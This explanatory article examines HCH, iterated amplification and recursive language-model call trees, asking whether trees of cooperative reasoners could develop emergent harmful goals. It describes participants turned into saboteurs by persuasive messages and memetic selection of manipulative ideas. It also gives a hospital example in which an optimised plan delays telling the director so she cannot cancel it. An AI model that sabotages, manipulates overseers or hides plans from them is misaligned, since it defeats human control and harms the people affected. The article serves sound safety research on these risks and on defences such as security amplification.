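# What the absence of emergent goal pursuit in language-model call trees shows, and what it does not

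## What are HCH and language-model call trees, and what is being looked for in them?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised arrangement for answering questions. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine gives exactly the answers that this person would give with the help of the same machine. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use HCH as a thought experiment and as a target for training. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first posted the definition in January 2016 and later put it on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018).

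Christiano names the person Hugh. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. This forms a tree, with one Hugh at the top and the copies each Hugh consults directly below him. Nobody could build this, but the definition is exact. If $H(Q, M)$ is the answer Hugh gives to question $Q$ when he can consult a machine $M$, then HCH is a machine $M$ for which $M(Q) = H(Q, M)$ for every question $Q$. Mathematicians call such an $M$ a fixed point, because Hugh gives the same answers as $M$ when he can consult it.

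Suppose Hugh has to say which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, an example from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). He cannot tell by looking, so he asks one copy of himself which design is more useful, another which costs less in total, and a third what could go wrong with each. The copy with the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The copy with the construction question asks what comparable projects have cost and how this project differs from them. A person with some records to hand can answer those two questions without splitting them further. One copy uses the answers to estimate the cost of construction, the copy above combines that estimate with maintenance and disruption, and the Hugh at the top weighs cost against usefulness and risk. Hugh and the copies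 below him all have to make value judgments as they do this, such as how much a cheaper fare is worth or how to trade costs now against costs in thirty years.

Whether the splitting stops depends on Hugh. Readers of Christiano's post raised this issue, and one replied that Hugh will normally finish if he answers what he can and divides only what he can't, but that passing every question on unchanged creates an endless chain in which nobody does any work. If the chain never ends, more than one machine satisfies the definition, and every copy might return some strange answer merely because the copy below returned it. Christiano accepted this, and added that anyone who finds a bad solution has to do some work to rule it out.

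Christiano proposed HCH as a precise stand-in for what he calls "a human's enlightened judgment", a vague idea that means roughly what a person would conclude after much more thought than anyone has time for. The definition doesn't settle how good HCH's judgment would be. A reader asked what a limited version could do, with ten levels, ten consultations per person and one day of thinking each. Counting the person at the top as the first level, that version contains about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh and some three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that it could "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if participants could pass around references to material too long to copy out, but he said that most people were less optimistic.

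HCH is also the target of a training method called iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X. H splits a question into sub-questions, gives them to copies of X and combines their answers into one. X then learns to predict the answers of this small team. At first X returns noise, so H works alone and X learns the easy answers H can give without help. H then uses X to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The large tree never runs. Each round involves a single layer of splitting, and the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way. The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the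 human. They are evidence that the training can be stable, but they don't show how a tree of people would behave.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that a model trained over repeated rounds to imitate the team would become HCH in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time. The safety of the method therefore depends in part on the safety of HCH. Hubinger hopes that, since the limit consists entirely of humans, all the optimising in it will come from them and not from "memetic selection", in which ideas spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. Researchers look for hidden goals in call trees because they worry that this hope could fail even if every Hugh means well.

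Christiano defined some versions that people could build. In HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P replaces the perfect imitation, and the output is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Another version, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm A (one that learns by trial and reward) to produce the output the human would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. A third uses a prediction market. None of these can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano left open whether they would keep reflecting the human's judgment, and thought that a more guarded human would make the system more faithful but less capable.

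Versions of HCH also differ in how participants communicate. In the version above, often called weak HCH, each consultation is a single question and answer, separate from all the others. In strong HCH, participants can hold longer exchanges, write to one another directly, and read and write a common memory. That memory is a shared channel, meaning a store or message system through which participants influence one another other than by asking and answering questions. The difference matters for worries about ideas that spread, because an idea in weak HCH can travel only inside a question or an answer, while in strong HCH it can also stay in the common memory until somebody reads it.

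### Call trees

A call tree forms when one language-model call starts others, which may start more, and the answers pass back up. Each call is a component of the tree, as each human is a component of HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the simplest kind. The model opens a fresh local context for a sub-problem, works there, and returns only the answer to the parent call. While working, it reads only the text of its own sub-problem and sees none of the parent's work except what the parent included in the request.

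The size of a call tree depends on its depth, which is the number of layers of calls below the first one, and its branching, which is the number of calls that each component starts. Ought, a non-profit research group that worked on Christiano's ideas, includes a recipe for building one in its programming tutorial *Recursive amplification*. At depth 0 the model answers the question directly. At depth 1 it first gets answers to some sub-questions, and at depth 2 those sub-questions have sub-questions of their own. The prompt in Ought's *Asking subquestions* calls for two to five sub-questions each time. A tree with branching $b$ and depth $d$ contains $1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$ answers, so a depth-2 run of Ought's recipe produces between 7 and 31.

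The parts of HCH and of a call tree correspond fairly well, though not perfectly:

| HCH | Call tree | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh or a copy of Hugh | A component (one model call) | Every Hugh is the same person; a tree may mix several models |
| The question | The prompt | A prompt usually carries the programmers' instructions as well |
| Consulting the machine | Starting a sub-call | Hugh decides freely when to consult; in a call tree, code may decide |
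| The answer | The returned text | Code may cut or reformat the text before the parent reads it |
| No limit on depth | A maximum depth | Programmers usually set the maximum in advance |

The third row concerns orchestration, meaning what decides which calls happen and what goes into each. Orchestration is fixed if programmers wrote it beforehand and model-written if a model decides during the run. In Ought's recipe it is almost entirely fixed. The code sets the depth and the order of events, and the model writes only the sub-questions and the answers. More recent systems leave more to the model. In the best-known design, from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model writes small programs that call models on pieces of a long text. Such a program can loop over thousands of pieces and start a call for each, so the tree can be very wide but shallow.

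### Goals, emergent and inherited

An observer looks for goal pursuit in these trees, meaning behaviour that keeps steering towards one outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first. This is a test of behaviour, so it requires no view about whether or what the system thinks. The observer notes an outcome that the system tends to reach, blocks the way it got there, and watches what happens. Suppose a call tree that summarises company reports keeps recommending one supplier. If the recommendation disappears when a misleading sentence is deleted from one report, the cause was an error in the input. If the recommendation comes back through a different report, and then, after that report is removed too, through a slanted cost comparison, the behaviour begins to look like pursuit of a goal. One such recovery could be luck, but a series of them against different obstacles is hard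 to explain that way.

Passing the test does not show where the goal came from, which is what matters for HCH. Suppose an office produces a weekly report that nobody reads. Each clerk fills in one page, which requires a figure from the previous clerk, and wants only to finish the page without holding up a colleague. When a manager abolishes the form, a clerk who needs a figure finds an old copy and sends it round. When the manager cancels the meeting where people handed the report over, they start emailing the pages. The office as a whole keeps producing the report despite repeated attempts to end it, even though every clerk would gladly see it go. Keeping the report going is an emergent goal because the whole system pursues it, although nobody gave it to any member and no member started with it.

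Now change one fact. The head of accounts owes her position to the report, and it is she who digs out the old form and suggests the emails. From outside, the office behaves just as it did before. But the goal is inherited, because the system pursues it only since one of its members already had it. Moving people around would show this. Put the head of accounts in another office and she will start a weekly report there, while the clerks from the first version, each placed in a new job, will revive nothing. (The border can blur. A clerk who needs one figure does want a small piece of the report to exist, and if enough clerks want enough small pieces, people could reasonably disagree about which label fits.)

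We can apply the same check to call trees by running each component alone, on the inputs it received inside the tree, to see whether it steers towards the outcome by itself. If it does, the finding is about the model and its training, and would be worrying even without a tree. The worry about HCH is that the way well-meaning people are connected could create an emergent goal, one that none of them has. A goal that the user set for the tree is neither emergent nor surprising.

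### The observation and its limits

The failures described in published accounts of recursive language-model calls look like incompetence. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) lists invented values, garbled output and endless re-checking, and Zhang and colleagues report programming errors that spread from a call to its sub-calls. Neither account describes a tree that kept pursuing a goal its component calls did not have.

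Three features of these systems limit how much that absence can reveal about HCH.

The language-model trees are shallow. Zhang and colleagues allowed a maximum depth of three, and the failures in *Think, But Don't Overthink* come from runs at depth one or two. HCH has unlimited depth, and even Christiano's limited version has ten levels. Depth also affects what a model can compute. According to a theorem in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), recursion to a constant depth gives a model no computational advantage over working in a single context, while recursion without a depth limit gives exponentially more power. If an emergent goal needs many layers to form, the language-model trees have so far been too shallow to produce one.

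In language-model call trees, fixed code does much of the organising. This is clearest in Ought's recipe, where the model does not control how far the tree grows. The model in a Recursive Language Model has much more freedom because it writes its own calls, but programmers chose the loop it runs in and the depth limit. In HCH, Hugh can reorganise the whole process if he thinks it wise. He can ask his copies how best to divide the problem, or whether to divide it at all.

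Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on existing models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which nobody had trained for recursion. The main exception was a small model that they trained on 1,000 recorded runs, focusing on teaching the top call to manage the others. Using models trained outside the tree makes these systems more like HCH in one respect, since Hugh also learned his skills outside the tree. It makes them less like iterated amplification, in which every round trains the model on the output of a team that includes copies of itself. A habit that arises in that team can therefore pass into the next version of every member.

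## How could a tree of well-meaning reasoners come to pursue a harmful goal?

Christiano expects that in a group of copies of himself, each copy would be corrigible, meaning inclined to cooperate with the people in charge, including when they correct or stop the system. Every copy would try to be honest, follow instructions and help the group catch its mistakes. But he doesn't think this guarantees that the group as a whole would be corrigible. A message could turn one participant against the project. An idea could change as it spreads, until it influences how the participants who hold it behave. Or a few sensible sub-questions could together produce a search for something nobody wants.

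### A message that turns a participant

Christiano calls a sequence of messages an "attack" if it makes someone who was cooperating stop. It might be a threat, a clever argument for sabotage, or a text that exploits a quirk of the human mind. Suppose one copy of Hugh, while reading about the cost of tunnels, finds an argument that the exercise is doing terrible harm and that he must quietly ruin it. If he accepts the argument, he can put it in his answer. The parent copy that reads the answer is the same person with much the same knowledge, so he will probably accept the argument too and can then repeat it in his questions to other copies.

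In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), the alignment researcher William Saunders notes that the first copy could go wrong by chance or because somebody hid an attack in the original question. A chance failure is more likely in a bigger tree because there are more copies that could go wrong.

The check from the previous section, running a component alone on the inputs it received, would give a clear result here, because Hugh would become a saboteur even if he read the same argument alone. The goal is his once he has read the message, and the tree only delivers and spreads the message. If an outsider planted the argument, the goal isn't emergent. The harder case for HCH is an attack that the tree produces by itself, which requires some process inside the tree that finds such messages.

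### An idea that evolves as it spreads

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how this could happen. Somewhere far down the tree, a copy ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. Most parents will drop most such messages, but occasionally one will seem important enough to pass on. In Christiano's limited version of HCH, which has 1.1 billion copies, there would be about 1,100 of these messages if one copy in a million wrote one. Where branches join, each parent has to choose which messages to pass further up. The message that reaches the top has therefore been selected many times for persuasiveness, and truth helped only so far as it made a message more persuasive. Wentworth argues that this selection happens even if everybody is doing their best.

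The shape of the tree affects how such a contest runs. Each answer goes to a single parent, so a message that only moves up doesn't multiply, and in a tree of ten levels it passes between participants at most nine times. It multiplies when a parent repeats it in questions to several new copies. An idea that goes up one level and then down to ten copies has ten new chances to change into something that spreads better. Ideas can travel more freely in strong HCH, where a message can include a pointer that lets its reader contact another participant.

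A reader in one discussion of HCH suggested thinking of these ideas as attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that a system tends to fall back into. If a participant receives a slightly garbled version of such an idea, his own habits of thought lead him to write out a cleaner one. A thought that people find natural would therefore spread much better than a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people into copying it, since a small copying error would destroy the pattern. Finding a fragile attack like that usually takes an adversary who searches for it, whereas people can arrive at an attractor just by thinking as they normally do.

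An urgent message that is only a fixed warning may be catchy, but it is still some way from a goal. It might come closer if it included a request that each reader work out how best to convince the next. Participants who believed the message would then find a better argument for a sceptical reader, write a shorter one where the rules limit the length of answers, and try another branch if someone blocked the idea in one. That behaviour passes the test for goal pursuit, although each participant thinks he is merely passing on something important. Christiano's concern is that selection could continue until some patterns are powerful consequentialists, meaning things that choose actions for their results. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Selection might stop at slogans, and Wentworth's description of the contest gives no reason why it must go further.

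### Harmless questions that add up to a harmful search

Christiano's other concern can arise without any persuasion. Suppose the director of a hospital asks the tree how to run the outpatient clinic. Hugh splits the question in a way that looks natural. First he asks, "What does the director want?", and a copy answers that she wants shorter waits, lower costs and fewer complaints. Then he asks, "Which policy is best by those measures?", and the copies below him compare thousands of policies. The policy that scores best gives every patient an early appointment with a nurse who only takes their name, which counts as the end of their wait, and makes the complaints form so long that people give up. It also includes a delay in telling the director how it works, because she might cancel it and the figures would get worse.

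Nobody in the tree wanted this outcome. One copy described the director's wishes as well as he could in a short answer, and the others honestly searched for whatever scored highest on that description. Saunders explains that this split produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, and that the approximation may be wrong in ways that matter. A strong search makes the errors worse. If the errors in the scores are independent of the policies' true quality, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winning policy's apparent advantage is error. Searching more policies raises both the winner's score and the amount of error in it.

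The result can also behave like a pursued goal. If the director bans the long form and someone asks the second question again, the search returns the next-best way to discourage complaints. The goal is emergent because no participant started out wanting to suppress complaints and nobody gave them that goal.

The three routes need quite different conditions:

| Route | Size | Generations (rounds of copying) | Copying | Freedom to delegate |
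|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message turns a participant | One copy, if someone plants the message; many, if a copy has to meet it by chance | None to turn the first copy, a few to spread further | Participants repeat text that they have read | Little, though a turned copy can do more harm if it can choose whom to ask |
| An idea evolves | Large, so that many variants compete | Many | Accurate enough to preserve what works, with some variation | A lot, since readers must be able to act on the idea and send it to others |
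| Harmless questions add up | A few calls, if one of them can search well | None | None | Enough to ask the second question, unless programmers have already written it into the code |

The last row matters for judging language-model call trees. A shallow tree could carry out a harmful search if its programmers gave it the two questions and the model answering the second was good at finding high-scoring plans. But an idea has very little opportunity to evolve in a tree of two or three levels.

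### Chance failures and shared failures

Christiano divides the defence into two problems, which he calls reliability amplification and security amplification.

Reliability amplification means combining several agents that probably behave well into a group that behaves well more reliably. Christiano imagines that he has an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. The aim is to build a group that fails this way on only one day in a billion. If three copies of him decide separately and the majority wins, the group fails only when at least two have the urge on the same day. If the urges are independent, the probability of that is about three in a trillion.

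Majority voting does not protect against an attack that works on every voter. If a clever argument persuades Hugh to sabotage the project, it will also persuade ten copies of Hugh, and their majority vote will confirm the sabotage. HCH is especially vulnerable to shared failures because every participant is the same person. Security amplification, the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them, therefore requires something other than voting.

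### Splitting questions until they are too simple to be dangerous

Christiano proposes that no participant should ever see anything complicated enough to contain an attack. He assumes that an attack on one person requires some minimum complexity, and that the group can split questions until every piece falls below it. An attack on the group must still work after the splitting, so it has to be more complicated than an attack on one person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds of this grouping nobody could feasibly find an attack.

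This requires a measure of complexity, and Christiano defines one by how unlikely a question is. Imagine asking him for a random query, where a query is anything that someone can ask through a text channel. He picks at random among all the ways of choosing a query that aren't actively malicious. He might type random characters, or think of something in his life and ask about it. Half of the time, he first generates a random query and then returns a random sub-query that comes up in answering it. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that this procedure produces the query $Q$. Its complexity is

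$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is in bits, and each extra bit makes a query half as likely. A common question such as "When did this happen?" has low complexity, while a long message tuned to manipulate one particular reader has very high complexity.

Now suppose that answering $Q$ involves a sub-query $S$. Many other queries may involve $S$ too. Someone could need the cost of a kilometre of tunnel in order to judge a metro in Lyon, a road in Norway or a water main in Chicago. Call all the queries that lead to $S$ (including $Q$) $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$, and suppose that each query has $N$ sub-queries. The procedure takes the sub-query route half of the time, and then picks each sub-query with probability $1/N$, so

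$$\mu(S) \geq \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

The sub-query is sure to be simpler than $Q$ if the right-hand side is greater than $\mu(Q)$, which happens when $Q$ accounts for less than $1/(2N)$ of the total probability of the queries that could have led to $S$. This means that someone who saw only the sub-query shouldn't be able to guess the original question with much confidence.

Christiano's example has 16 sub-queries per query, so $2N$ is 32, or $2^5$, and each sub-query has to lose about 5 bits of information about the original before the bound guarantees a drop in complexity. Suppose $Q$ has a complexity of 60 bits and 1,024 equally likely queries lead to $S$. Someone who sees only $S$ is missing 10 bits of information about which query it came from. The splitting adds 5 bits to the bound and the missing information subtracts 10, so the complexity of $S$ is at most 55 bits. With only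 32 such queries, the bound stays at 60 bits. If $S$ repeats $Q$ word for word and no other query leads to it, the bound rises to 65.

The last case shows how the defence would fail in practice. Splitting protects the group only if participants leave things out of what they pass on. A participant who forwards an entire suspicious message and asks "What do you make of this?" forwards the entire attack with it.

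Christiano expects a better definition to replace this one. He also thinks the calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because the procedure can produce simple sub-queries in ways other than splitting larger ones. But the argument needs every query above some basic level to split into strictly simpler pieces. Nobody has shown that difficult questions do, and a better definition may not close that gap.

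### How simple is simple enough?

Christiano estimates how complicated an attack on an unaided human must be by considering a thoughtful researcher who has heard about every danger anyone can think of. One person writing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. On these figures, a small team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random queries.

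Christiano wrote that he would feel "pretty safe" relying on $10^8$ queries containing no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like $10^{30}$. He didn't know whether attacks would start to appear nearer the lower number or the higher one. Both figures are his intuitions about a search he proposed.

Saunders puts the same range in more familiar units by treating the figures as the number of different inputs a participant might ever see. A set of $10^8$ inputs corresponds to about ten words of ordinary English or six pixels of a coarse greyscale image, and a set of $10^{30}$ to about 38 words or 24 pixels. Christiano was instead counting queries drawn at random, but the two readings are related. Since probabilities add up to one, at most $10^8$ queries can each have a probability of $10^{-8}$ or more, so a person who sees only queries below that level of complexity faces at most 100 million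 possibilities. On either reading, Christiano is confident about participants who read a short sentence at a time and has no confidence in participants who read a paragraph.

### Working without seeing the whole

People can't do much with ten words unless they can handle larger things indirectly. Christiano's method for this is meta-execution, in which a message consists of a little text and pointers to other messages or participants. Someone who receives "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]" sees those words and two coloured labels. He can open a label to see what is behind it, create a new participant, send a message and read the reply, or finish by sending his own reply. By passing labels along without opening them, the group can process a document that no member has read.

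Christiano illustrates the benefit with a participant who fails whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The group first splits the incoming text into words and assigns each word to a copy of him who has seen only that word and can answer questions about it. Other copies build up the meaning. One works with "the assertion that [x] satisfies [y]", another finds that [y] means not doing some activity, and a third learns what the activity is. The group can grasp the sentence without anyone reading the dangerous phrase. An attacker would now have to get a participant to compose the phrase himself, and participants can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

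Arguments are harder to defend against than phrases because somebody eventually has to judge whether the argument is good. Christiano would split that judgment too, asking separately whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether a series of such steps should convince anyone. This could fail if a bad argument still looked convincing when people examined their reasons for accepting it, then examined that examination, and so on, because splitting the judgment further would never expose the problem. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure we should call such an argument bad.

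The method prevents a group from using some knowledge that its members can't put into words. A translator who reads a whole French sentence draws on a feel for the language that she can't explain, and a group in which nobody reads more than a fragment can't use it. After enough rounds, Christiano says, the group may know no French at all and have to recommend a dictionary. Saunders draws a more general conclusion. If each participant can receive only a fixed, limited set of inputs, one could replace the person with a table of their responses. Any wisdom in the system must then come from how people arranged the look-ups. Christiano hopes that enough of these limited participants could still reason about anything, and that they could learn to use outside experts safely. In a later note he kept the general approach but concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own.

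### What the defence leaves open

Splitting questions addresses messages that corrupt a participant. It doesn't by itself show that a group of cooperative people is cooperative as a whole, and Christiano lists this as a separate assumption the proposal requires.

He thinks evolving ideas are probably manageable, because reliability and security amplification apply to groups as well as individuals. A long, elaborate message would have difficulty spreading through a group that never passes on more than a few words at a time. But he also says that the subject confuses him and that the tools for analysing it are missing.

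Christiano's later work adds a requirement he calls universality. HCH would be universal if, for any sufficiently simple computation, we could expect a version of HCH with access to that computation to be better informed than the computation itself. He counts evolving ideas among the things HCH would need to match in this way. If a pattern in the tree embodied a plan to put a working back door into a computer design, a universal HCH would also know about the back door and could refuse the design. This would remove the danger without stopping ideas from evolving. However, Christiano has no proof that HCH is universal. He doubts that a group would be universal if its members read inputs of any length, because complicated inputs are likely to make people behave badly. The requirement therefore again favors participants who see very little.

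Christiano is less hopeful that people could avoid the harmful search by good sense alone. Hugh would need to recognise, before he asked the second question about the hospital, that this kind of optimisation tends to escape the director's control. Christiano can imagine a sufficiently paranoid person managing this today. He is optimistic mainly because he expects researchers to develop a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

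### Is the worry sound?

Hubinger gives the simplest reason to doubt that this could happen. He argues that HCH consists of humans, and that if we can tell them not to do things like run arbitrary programs by hand, there is a strong case that the group will mean well. Every step in the tree would then be an ordinary human thought. The instruction is needed because a large enough group of people working by hand can carry out any computer program, including a hostile AI, without understanding it.

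One reader replied that human society is also a group of humans, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Another pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its members refuse everything except simple arithmetic, so calling it safe means little without specifying how capable it is. Hubinger accepted the second point. He thought a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned.

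The comparison with society is weaker than it looks, as Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, has argued. Members of real organisations have different interests, and their time is expensive. Economic theories of why firms and bureaucracies work badly depend on those differing interests, and Dai argues that most of the inefficiency they predict would disappear if everyone's interests were the same. In HCH, everyone has the same values and labour is unlimited. Dai is sceptical of HCH on other grounds, but he wanted to know why these advantages would still not be enough.

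Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared an aim and weren't trying to take credit from one another, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. In his view, the hard part is often finding out which contribution helped, even when nobody is cheating. He added that people, including copies of Hugh, reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, and that answers that omit this evidence will get passed further up the tree.

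Neither side of this exchange settles whether harmful goals would arise. Trouble in a friendly start-up is evidence that shared values don't make a group efficient, but an inefficient group gives poor answers without pursuing any goal. The reflex to hide contrary evidence is more relevant, since it gives misleading messages an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But it supports only the claim that the top of the tree may receive something persuasive and false, not the stronger claim that ideas in the tree will come to act like agents. Wentworth himself doubted that selection among ideas would cripple a society of copies of him, because they would be watching for it. He then distrusted his own confidence, because most people probably think the same about themselves and most of them are wrong.

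Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a deeper objection in an exchange with Christiano. If good people operate the parts of a computer and none of them knows what it is computing, their goodness has no influence on the result. Yudkowsky asked how people who each live for one day, and who start out knowing only arithmetic, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspected they could only do it by running a larger process that none of them understood. That process might search for answers the participants would approve of, and he expected such a search to find ways of manipulating them. The search would then produce the very attacks that security amplification is meant to keep out.

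Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can collectively carry out harmful optimisation. But he replied that misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures, and his plan is to add capability without adding those pressures. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. They disagree about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts while somebody still understands enough of the whole to object.

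Much of Hubinger's reassurance depends on the same point. In the hospital example, a copy who saw the complete plan would notice that patients were getting no treatment, and would say so. If a thousand copies each score one clause of the plan, perhaps nobody notices. The defence against attacks keeps each participant's view as small as possible, which pushes HCH towards this divided arrangement. Hubinger doubts that participants with such a small view could achieve much, and has in mind people who can read whole documents. Those people could spot a perverse plan, but they could also read the whole of a persuasive argument for sabotage. Protecting against one route therefore seems to weaken protection against the other, and neither Christiano nor his critics have described a version of HCH that is clearly safe from both and still capable.

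Christiano suggested resolving his disagreement with Yudkowsky by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differ, and then running the experiment.

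## How do today's call trees fail?

People already use call trees for real work, and several groups of researchers have read the records of failed runs to find out what went wrong. They describe a lot of confusion, but none reports a tree pursuing a goal of its own. How much that tells us depends partly on what happened in the runs and partly on what the researchers were looking for.

### Recursive Language Models

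Language models use a text less well as it gets longer, and past a certain length they can't process it at all. A Recursive Language Model avoids the problem by keeping the text outside the model, in a variable in an interactive Python session. The model at the top of the tree, the root, receives only the text's length, its beginning and a way to access the rest. The root writes code, the session runs it, and the root receives a shortened version of the printed output. The code can search the text, cut it into pieces, call another model on each piece and store the replies in more variables. The root continues writing code this way until it marks something as its final answer.

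A test called OOLONG shows why the sub-calls matter. The model receives a list of about 3,000 trivia questions and has to work out, for example, whether questions about numbers outnumber questions about abstract concepts. A keyword search isn't enough, because a model has to read each question to tell what kind of answer it calls for. But the root can write a loop that sends the questions to sub-calls in batches, collects the labels and counts them.

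Zhang and colleagues tried four settings for the maximum depth. At depth 0 the root writes code but can't call another model. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at depths 2 and 3 the models it calls get Python sessions of their own and can make further calls. In the May 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5 improved with every level on a harder variant of OOLONG, which asks for all the pairs of users whose questions meet some condition. It scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, 43.9 at depth 0, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. (A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answered the sub-calls.)

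Qwen3-Coder's score on the ordinary version of OOLONG instead fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, and was 32.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that would not run, and once its sub-calls had their own sessions, they could make the same mistake. But on questions that required combining facts from a thousand documents, its score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2.

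In one of Qwen3-Coder's failed runs, the root had a complete list of pairs stored in a variable after its first step. When its attempt to return the list failed, it started checking the list, then rebuilt it several times with new sub-calls. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, the root wrote a new one without using anything it had stored, and that answer was wrong. In other runs, Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls for a simple question on which GPT-5 made about ten, and some models returned their plan as the final answer. A system that discards its own finished work doesn't look like it is scheming, although such confusion may not rule out a goal as firmly as it seems to.

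### One level deeper

Daren Wang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong repeated some of these tests in March 2026 with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added runs at depth 2. *Think, But Don't Overthink* gives these scores:

| Test | Setting | DeepSeek v3.2 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number hidden in a long text | Model alone | 100 | 100 |
| | Depth 1 | 85 | 90 |
| | Depth 2 | 70 | 90 |
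| OOLONG | Model alone | 0 | 86.6 |
| | Depth 1 | 42.1 | 60 |
| | Depth 2 | 33.7 | 55 |

The runs also became much slower. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find the hidden number by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

In the hidden-number test at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers for unknown" in the text. It answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model lose track of the text. The question's strange wording may have contributed, since without the text "magic numbers" suggests the physics term. In another depth-2 run, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes labelling, tallying and re-checking, and never gave its answer in the required form. At both depth 1 and depth 2, Kimi K2 returned a line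 of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop from 85 to 70 is a difference of three questions, and Kimi K2's drop from 60 to 55 is a difference of about one, so chance could easily explain either. DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is also misleading, because Wang found that the model had worked out the answers but put them inside long explanations that the scoring program could not accept. The evidence for the slowdown is much stronger than the evidence for the loss of accuracy.

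Later work suggests that models can learn to handle the extra depth. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, gave models four tasks, each unlocked by solving the one before. A model they had trained to manage sub-calls solved all four in 55.2% of attempts, usually by working through them itself. A hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh sub-call lowered this to 47.2%. Training the model to delegate in this way raised it to 77.5%, at depth 3. The recursion training didn't help the original model, which lacked the earlier training and fell from 19.3% to 9.9%. Wang's models had no such practice, so their trouble at depth 2 may have come more from inexperience than from depth itself. The extra levels here also formed a chain, with each call passing the remaining work to one successor, which is simpler than the branching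 tree of HCH.

### Teams with fixed roles

A larger body of evidence comes from teams of agents, meaning language models that use tools over many steps. Not all of these teams are strict call trees, because the agents often talk back and forth, but many have a supervisor that hands out work and collects the results. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven such systems and found that they failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

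Six experts read 150 recorded runs from five of the systems. Without a fixed list of faults, they noted whatever seemed to go wrong and grouped their notes until further runs added nothing new. This produced a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST. Three annotators then tested and revised the definitions on 15 runs, and their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's model o1 labelled most of the full collection of 1,642 runs. In a test against human labels, o1 scored 0.77 on the same scale and found 77% of the failures the humans had marked.

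In the latest version, system design problems account for about 44.2% of the recorded failures. The most common is needlessly repeating a finished step, at 15.7%. Another is disobeying the task's requirements. For example, a user asked ChatDev, a simulated software company, for a word game with a new random word each day and no fixed word list, and it wrote a game with a fixed list.

Another 32.4% of failures come from misalignment between agents, which here means poor coordination, not harmful goals. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and they kept failing to log in. The remaining 23.5% are failures of checking, as when ChatDev's reviewers confirmed that a chess program compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess.

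Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these faults come from how a team is organised. For example, ChatDev's product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. They rewrote the roles so that only senior agents could end a discussion, and told the reviewers to look for unusual cases. With the same model, ChatDev's success rate on one set of programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%. This supports one part of the worry about HCH, since changing how the members worked together changed what the group did, but the change was in how often the group failed at its task.

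### Agents that organise their own teams

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best, and programmers had fixed most of the roles in advance. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents that use models closer to the best and decide during a run whether to start sub-agents and what to give them: Codex (on GPT-5.4), Claude Code (on Opus 5) and Kimi Code (on K3). Each attempted 354 programming tasks twice, once with sub-agents and once without. On the hardest tasks in one set, Claude Code started an average of 134 sub-agents per task.

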